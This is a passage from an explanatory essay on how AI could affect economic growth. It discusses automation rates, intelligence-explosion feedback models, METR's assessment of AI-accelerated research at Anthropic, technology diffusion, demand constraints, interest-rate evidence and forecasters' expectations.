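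The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues suggest that automation could be faster still. In their substantial scenario, AI takes over about 9 percent of human work by 2030, or roughly 2.5 percent of the remaining work each year from mid-2026, which is between Jones and Tonetti's two rates. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27 percent, or about 9 percent of the remaining work each year, more than twice the computer-industry rate. By the AI tool's estimates, no industry that Jones and Tonetti studied has automated that fast over a long period, but automation faster than the computer industry's is clearly conceivable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

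### What the model leaves out

Coey also objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. He expects companies to aim research at the bottlenecks, because removing them is worth the most. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some support for this. In their model, when σ is below one, investors put more capital into tasks with little data, and automation continues to spread. Jones and Tonetti could reply that inventors have always had a reason to work on bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes the effect. That reply is reasonable unless AI makes bottlenecks much easier to remove.

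Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes them in effect, because it counts any machine that does a task as capital. Adding them separately would change the results only if digital workers could do tasks that the model's machines can't. In that case, the disagreement is about how soon AI can do the remaining human tasks, and changing the model's equations can't settle it.

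A stronger objection is that the model doesn't let machines help people within a task. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. They argue that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950. But workers have computers, and AI already helps customer support agents resolve more issues per hour. Jones and Tonetti would divide such a job into smaller tasks, count the machine's part as automated and leave the rest to the person. This approach is consistent, but it makes the result depend on how finely they divide the work. If AI helped people improve by 2 percent a year at the tasks that always need them, long-run growth would settle at about 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

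Coey's remaining objection is that the model assumes fixed returns to research and doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. It therefore can't represent AI that makes scientists better at finding ideas, or AI that speeds up its own improvement long before it can do most other work.

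## Automating research, including research on AI

AI could speed up growth long before machines can do every task, by speeding up the discovery of new technology. Economists represent discovery with the idea production function. One common version is

growth of technology = c × R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. λ is at most one, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

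Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find in many fields. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Korinek and colleagues take a β of 3.1 for the whole US economy from that work and set λ to one, which means research effort must grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing at 1 percent.

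With these values, a one-time doubling of research effort would immediately raise TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. Growth would then fall to 1.6 percent after ten years, 1.2 percent after thirty, and eventually back to 1 percent. Productivity would end up about 25 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling.

### When AI does the research

The response can be very different if better technology also adds researchers. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than people would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a version that depends on software alone. AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

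Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 0.5, doubling cumulative research makes software, and therefore the workforce, only 1.4 times as large or as good, so each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last. If r is 1, the workforce doubles too, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

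The table shows how many months each doubling of software quality takes if the first takes a year and λ is one.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | Fades |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Accelerates slowly |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Accelerates quickly |

Software quality would become infinite after about three and a half years if r were 2, and after about nine years if r were 1.2. Software quality can't actually become infinite, and r may fall as the easier improvements run out. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rising difficulty can end an acceleration that has already begun.

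Researchers usually estimate r from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the conventional model implies an explosion once AI does the research.

### Several weak loops together

Software is only one way AI could help produce more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Explosive growth here means a growth rate that keeps rising. AI can help design better software and chips, and improve technology in general. It also raises output, and people can spend some of the extra on chips and research.

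*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the work, reports that growth explodes if AI does 13 percent of the tasks that workers used to do in every sector. A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. The amount of work AI does depends on software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, and percentage gains in each add up. Chip density doubled about 20 times over four decades while research effort doubled a little over four times, or about five doublings of density per doubling of research effort. The calculation assumes that software quality doubles once per doubling of research effort, which is within the range of published estimates.

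| Loop | Extra AI work from 1% more human-equivalent work | Extra AI work from 1% more AI work, if AI does 13% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 5% | 0.65% |
| Better software | 1% | 0.13% |
| More output, which buys more chips | 1% | 0.13% |
| Better general technology, which also raises output | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| All four | 7.5% | About 1% |

Each loop alone returns less than is put into it, so its effect would fade. Together, the loops return about as much as is put in, and any further automation makes growth explosive. The chip loop contributes most. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

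Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. In the substantial scenario for 2030, AI takes over about 9 percent of human work, but that scenario covers only cognitive occupations, while the threshold requires automation in every sector. Even an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to reach explosive growth.

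In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements, and they apply after AI has automated the research.

The 13 percent threshold depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, equals one. A task then keeps the same share of income however cheap it becomes, so additional AI work never loses its value. But computers' share of US business income fell after 2000, even as they improved enormously.

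If σ is below one, the loops weaken as AI becomes abundant. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 13 percent of tasks and the amount of AI work rises tenfold. A further 1 percent increase in AI work would then raise research or production by only 0.015 percent, compared with 0.13 percent at the start. An initial gain would lead, through the four loops together, to a further gain only about a tenth as large, and the acceleration would stop.

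Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for this. As with weak links in the production of goods, the outcome depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. In their best-known simulation, AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, so six years is better read as the speed of the feedback loops when nothing slows them than as a forecast.

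### Ability spreads compute thinly

Models of the software loop usually treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher. He separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. He then asks under what conditions progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

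Greater efficiency is like hiring more AI researchers. But if AI can do only half of the research tasks, people still have to do the other half. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI work would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be 366 times.

Greater capability raises this ceiling but does not increase the total amount of work the same chips can do. They have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. If a laboratory's chips can do as much work as its staff, total research can at most double, however many tasks AI learns to do. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

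Tadepalli measures each by its returns, the number of doublings gained per doubling of cumulative research. He pools four estimates and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92/0.86, gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one.

To measure capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still left to humans. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

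He also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and the evidence on efficiency is poor. One of his four sources estimates efficiency growth at 3.2-fold a year, another at only 9 percent a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold yearly fall in costs. If better software caused all of that fall, the efficiency returns would be about 3, but cheaper chips and competition between sellers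 probably account for some of it.

The capability estimate looks too high. If AI takes over 60 percent of the remaining human work each time its horizon doubles, an increase from 1 hour to 27 would let it take over nearly 99 percent, which is hard to believe while AI still does much worse at research that calls for judgement. But at the lowest value Tadepalli considers, about 30 percent per doubling, the capability returns are still about 1.4. His conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle therefore seems reasonable, at least within his model.

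### Experiments and the pace of research

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. An idea for training AI is of little use until somebody tests it, and chips that are running tests cannot run AI researchers at the same time.

The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. As a rough calculation, suppose computing power for experiments grew as fast, and that it contributes as much to progress as researchers do. Doubling both inputs would then give efficiency returns of about 0.9. With a fixed number of chips, only the number of researchers could double, and the returns would be about 0.45. Progress would then fade, much as in the first row of the earlier table on software.

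AI researchers might get around this limit by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. Tadepalli cites estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, which range from not at all to quite easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists modelling research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, as work still to be done. It also calls for measurements of the returns to research during periods when research effort is not growing at its usual steady rate. The lack of these measurements is a serious gap because an intelligence explosion would be such a period.

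Time also limits research, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A thousand researchers cannot always do in a day what one does in a thousand days. A sudden increase in AI researchers could therefore achieve less than the same increase spread over years. The historical data come from gradual increases, so past growth rates may overstate r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when research is already very fast, the time needed to develop each new model limits the acceleration. In its model, the whole AI industry can also accelerate when no single company could alone, provided improvements spread between companies.

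Progress could still become much faster despite these limits. They shift the odds toward a large but temporary speed-up and away from one that sustains itself on existing chips, and they make the supply of new chips more important.

### Why research adds so little in the 2030 scenarios

Korinek co-wrote both the model in which output can become infinite within six years and the scenarios in which AI adds at most 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030.

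In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, research effort rises only in line with GDP, so by 2030 it is 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. The extra effort raises the growth rate of the stock of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to about 2.2 percent. Because most of the extra GDP arrives after 2027, the faster rate has little time to enlarge the stock. Even if research effort stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would take decades to become about 10 percent larger, and would then stay only that far ahead.

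Because the scenarios fix AI's progress in advance, they also leave out the strongest feedback loops, in which AI helps improve its own software and chips. Korinek and colleagues note that any gains from AI improving itself are already part of the progress they assume. The scenarios keep only a weak loop, in which higher output leads to more research, which improves technology in general.

The 0.6 percent figure suggests that research outside AI would contribute little to growth by 2030, even if GDP rose very quickly. It is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion. If AI research accelerated sharply, the effect would appear as more capable AI, and the economy would move to a faster scenario.

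### Evidence from AI companies

AI companies report that AI already speeds up their research, but these reports are hard to turn into an estimate of overall progress. Kwa, one of the METR researchers who introduced time horizons, argues that more code doesn't necessarily mean equally faster research. A company that can produce code more easily may test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can at most double output.

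The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

Outside reviewers have begun to check the companies' claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. The report relied on a survey of how staff used AI, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

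METR then got access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Readers can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

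This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research. Faster progress on public tests is weaker evidence, since it can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced models trained to reason at length.

However, a doubling of research speed at one company does not show that r is above one, because AI assistance could double the pace once and then bring smaller and smaller gains. Ruling this out would require evidence that each improvement in AI speeds up the next by at least as much.

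Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that either observed or expected acceleration can meet. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate is therefore more informative about the present than this statement, which reflects Anthropic's expectations.

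In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the argument that automated researchers will be limited by the computing power their experiments need.

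### From faster research to faster growth

Some of AI's most impressive research results are in mathematics, where nobody has to build or test anything physical. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that a computer has checked the main proof. In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take an expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

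These results show that AI can now do some very difficult research tasks, some of them at almost no cost. They are less informative about fields that depend on experiments. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave its AI-discovered drug for lung scarring to the first patient in a large trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Cheaper AI reasoning may produce more candidate drugs, but trials must still allow time for patients to respond to them.

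More research output can also mean more work on familiar questions. Hao and colleagues, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. Some of the difference in output may be because more productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. Hill and Stein, also cited there, find the opposite in biology, where a system that predicts protein structures led researchers towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

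Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would transform growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up a transformation but might not cause one alone. The reason can be seen in the idea production function. If AI raised research effort tenfold throughout the economy, with β at 3.1 and λ at one, TFP growth would jump from 1 to 10 percent a year but fall below 3 percent within ten years. Productivity would by then be about 48 percent higher than otherwise. This very large gain would require ten times as much of everything research uses, including laboratories and clinical trials.

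Faster research on AI would affect the economy mainly by widening what AI can do, but people would still have to use it. In the substantial scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks. If an intelligence explosion raised that to 62.4 percent, which is all cognitive work, but people still used AI on only 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, the TFP gain by Hulten's approximation would be 0.6 × 0.624 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 7 percent instead of 3. If the gain on each instance also rose to the extreme scenario's level, the total would be about 12 percent. That is still slightly less than in the extreme scenario, where AI affects fewer tasks but people use it more.

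## How fast capability becomes output

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI is rapidly becoming more capable, yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They don't dispute the theory. A textbook growth model with harmless-looking inputs can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But Moll and Imas argue that such models depend on five assumptions, which must all hold in practice:

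1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, since growth could also be very fast if machines built more machines from existing designs. Automated research matters more if full automation is still far off, because it could make full automation happen sooner.

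Cyber incidents alone seem unlikely to hold growth down. An economy that loses 5 percent of its output to attacks every year is poorer, but it grows at the same rate as before. To cut growth from 15 to 10 percent, the losses would have to rise by about 4 percent of output each year. Attacks could do more damage indirectly, by making banks and hospitals afraid to give AI access to their systems.

The assumption about spending is much more important. Official statistics weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If factory goods were 20 percent of spending and their output doubled in a year while all other output stayed the same, GDP would grow by about 15 percent. But as goods get cheaper, people tend to spend more of their income on services that still need people. If the share of goods fell to 5 percent, another doubling would raise GDP by only about 3.5 percent.

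Moll has bet on slower growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. This rule excludes rebounds from recessions. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

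The bet covers a narrower claim than the essay. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, the essay would look badly wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth per person at the start of 2030 would be almost exactly 15 percent.

### How technologies spread

Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change production. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Computers followed a similar course. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

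Some technologies raise growth only while they spread. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares inventions like the light bulb, whose effect on growth ends once everybody has them, with ones like the dynamo, which keep leading to further inventions. If AI turned out to be more like the light bulb, fast adoption would bring a short boom and then a return to ordinary growth.

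People have taken up AI far faster than they took up electricity. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September. Businesses are behind individual users. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve (2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

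The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much work they do with it. A firm may count as a user because its marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot. Suppose all firms are the same size, half of them use AI, a third of the staff at those firms use it, and those people use it for a tenth of their work. Then people use AI for less than 2 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues assume a similar figure, 1.4 percent, for mid-2026.

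The speed of adoption affects how high growth gets, as well as when it starts. If AI could double output once every firm had fully adopted it, the gain would add about 15 percent a year to output if adoption took 5 years, about 7 percent if it took 10, and only 3.5 percent if it took 20. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that slow diffusion would merely delay an explosion in growth, but he is right only if growth can keep going after adoption is complete.

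AI that can install and manage itself would probably spread faster. An agent could connect itself to a firm's records, learn the firm's procedures from old documents and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers.

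Binder's comparison applies better to software than to whole organisations. An AI agent might write the code in a day, but it cannot grant itself access to confidential records, accept legal liability or make a manager close her department. New firms can avoid some of these difficulties by organising themselves around AI from the beginning. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites research by Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim, who find that start-ups of this kind have 25 percent fewer workers. But a new firm with 1 percent of its market would need between five and six years to reach half of it, even if its share doubled every year.

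### Organisational change as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They still call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, also describes electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean that they expect small effects.

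Kapoor and his co-authors disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. Their main example is medicine. When people predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, skeptics may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree, but they think the skeptics should also ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers.

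They also doubt that AI will soon get around these limits by improving itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

This account fits the history of electricity and computers, and it explains why a very capable system could have little effect on output for years. It is less useful for predicting how long the delay will last, because organisations can move much faster with a strong enough reason. In 2020, companies and regulators took Covid vaccines from the first designs to emergency approval in less than a year, a process that normally takes many years. If firms or governments saw slow adoption of AI as a comparable emergency, past diffusion rates would be a poor guide to its spread.

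### Factories, power and robots

Binder's case for faster growth avoids most of these organisational questions. He asks how quickly an economy of automated factories, mines and building sites could make a copy of itself. The answer does not depend on whether AI could replace a doctor or a babysitter.

He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. These let him work out how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy needs to produce more of them. He adds the cost of robots and computer chips to replace the workers. If owners reinvested everything, physical output would double about once a year. With building delays, doubling would take somewhat less than two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

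These rates are high because today's economy reinvests very little. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robots to staff new factories, owners could invest far more.

Robots do not yet work as quickly and reliably as people, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than their cost. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. If it matched a person's speed and reliability, it would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. His figures leave out electricity, repairs and the computing that controls the robot, but even at ten times the cost it would pay for itself in a little over a year.

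Binder also argues that production could grow substantially even if machines can't learn some tasks. If one task in twenty still needed people, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. But retraining takes time, and many of those workers would not live near the work or want to do it, so growth could slow well before the 20-fold limit.

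His own calculation of the transition gives much slower growth than annual doubling. If AGI arrived today, overall production would take several years to double for the first time, because the economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Doubling in four years would still be extraordinary, since it requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

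Binder therefore contradicts Moll and Imas less than the two titles suggest. Binder gives no date for AGI and measures physical output instead of GDP, while Moll and Imas forecast GDP up to about 2041. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s, both could be right. If it arrived in 2030, both could be right only if the transition went more slowly than Binder expects or if goods became a small part of what people buy.

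Current data centre construction shows how quickly investment can grow. According to Windfall Trust, the five largest cloud-computing companies invested about $380 billion in 2025. Estimates are $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, which would be about 19 percent of private fixed investment in the United States.

The supply of parts has not kept up. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for data centre inputs such as memory chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026. AI companies get some of their equipment by outbidding other buyers, so that part of the boom adds less to total output than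 the investment figures suggest. Binder predicts that an early robot boom would make physical goods more expensive for the same reason.

Some parts of the system take much longer to build than others. Korinek and colleagues assume that builders can install computing equipment within a year or two, but a new chip factory or major power line often takes several years. Companies also need permission from the people who live nearby, and economists in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists’ Outlook* (2026) expect local opposition to data centres, along with higher utility costs. A shortage of any one input can leave the others idle, as when a data centre is finished but has no power connection.

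Construction also makes GDP harder to interpret. According to an IMF article (2026), GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count the huge investments in equipment, and understate its wider effects because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. A jump in growth during the building boom would therefore not prove that AI was making other industries more productive.

### Who would buy the output

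Growth could also be slow because people who lose their jobs have less to spend. Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their wages. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day even though its machines could produce 10,000.

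In Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a simple model puts numbers on the idea:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend).

Baseline spending is what people would buy whatever their income. Suppose it is 38, workers spend 90 percent of any extra income, and owners spend 20 percent. When workers receive 60 percent of income, people spend an average of 62 percent of each extra dollar, and output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. If AI cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 percent. Suppose prices also fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output then drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

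This version leaves out investment. Normally, when owners save more, interest rates fall, and firms borrow the money to build things. Imas adds investment in a second example, where it starts at 15 percent of output. After the same fall in the labour share, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, output drops to about 37.

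Imas thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, but that an outright decline in output is unlikely. He expects the labour share to fall gradually, wealthy people to find new things to buy, and governments to respond with measures such as social insurance or a public investment fund that pays dividends to everyone.

Even a gradual fall in the labour share can eventually reduce output. With the numbers in the first example, output falls once the labour share drops below 57 percent, and Korinek and colleagues put it at 45 percent in their extreme scenario. Owners prevent a decline mainly by finding uses for their money. Imas calls investment of more than half of output unrealistic without many new opportunities, but Binder expects close to that much when robots can build more robots. Automation that takes away wages therefore causes a serious demand problem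 unless it also creates enough profitable investment.

An investment boom might still falter later for lack of consumer demand. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that automation would raise investment's share of output and so shrink the relative size of the consumer market. AI developers could then earn too little from consumers to justify further innovation. Firms can sell machines to other firms for a long time, but most investors eventually expect the machines to produce something that people or governments will buy.

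Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which decline comes more slowly. Young workers save for retirement, and their savings pay for new capital. When software replaces programmers, wages fall, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so the model has little bearing on growth before 2040.

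### What investors and forecasters expect

If investors expected very rapid growth, interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. In its simplest form,

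real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe,

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1 percent and γ at one, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would give 11 percent. A 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would add another 2 points in either case.

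Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds have recently yielded about 2.7 percent. By the simple formula, that is too low to be consistent with several decades of rapid growth or with a substantial yearly risk of catastrophe.

But uncertainty about the boom can greatly reduce its effect on the safe interest rate. In the model of Wachter and Wachter, expected growth rises from 2 to about 7 percent, yet the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point instead of the five the formula would give. Investors can't be sure the boom will come, so they want bonds that pay out even if it doesn't. The extra return they demand on shares rises by about 3 points. Current rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors do not regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but weak evidence against a modest chance of it.

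Companies' spending on data centres suggests that they are more optimistic. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies keep building data centres until another one would earn no profit. On that assumption, current investment plans make sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by about 170 percent. In their moderate scenario, the sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of the economy, and GDP is about 5 percent higher by 2030. That adds a little over one percentage point a year to growth, which is less than Moll and Imas allow for in their baseline. The companies could be wrong, or overbuilding to keep rivals from getting ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that the investment could become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

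Forecasting panels mostly expect slow change, in line with the median forecast of 2.5 percent US growth in the Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports the institute's finding that roughly four in five people in each group thought life at the end of 2030 would be broadly similar to life in 2026.

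The dates around 2050 are for a very demanding milestone. AI could transform the economy while a few occupations were still not automated. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's November evidence that progress had sped up.

Discussion has done little to reduce disagreement among forecasters. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament that asked participants how likely world economic growth was to exceed 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' did not change. Members of a smaller group then each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's reasoning, but still did not converge. The article concludes that the arguments are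 too weak to outweigh people's initial beliefs.

The Industrial Revolution is one source of those starting beliefs. Growth in British income per person rose about 15-fold, from 0.07 percent a year before 1650 to 1.02 percent after 1850, which can make a tenfold acceleration today seem possible. Clancy (2026) points out in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that the old average was tiny compared with normal yearly variation. Single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common then and are much rarer now. An acceleration of the same size relative to yearly variation would bring rich countries today to only about 2.8 percent a year. This weakens the historical precedent for 20 or 30 percent growth, but not the argument that machines could remove the limit set by the number of workers.

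## What jobs, pay and productivity show so far

By late 2026 AI had not visibly raised unemployment in the United States. The clearest change is among Americans in their early twenties, who are getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of that change AI caused.

None of the evidence on employment is as strong as a randomised trial. The workplace trials described earlier show how AI affects a person's speed, but they did not measure how many people firms employ. Studies of employment compare occupations exposed to AI with others, or AI users with non-users, and those groups may differ for other reasons. Employers' explanations of their own layoffs are even weaker evidence.

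### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up the work, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

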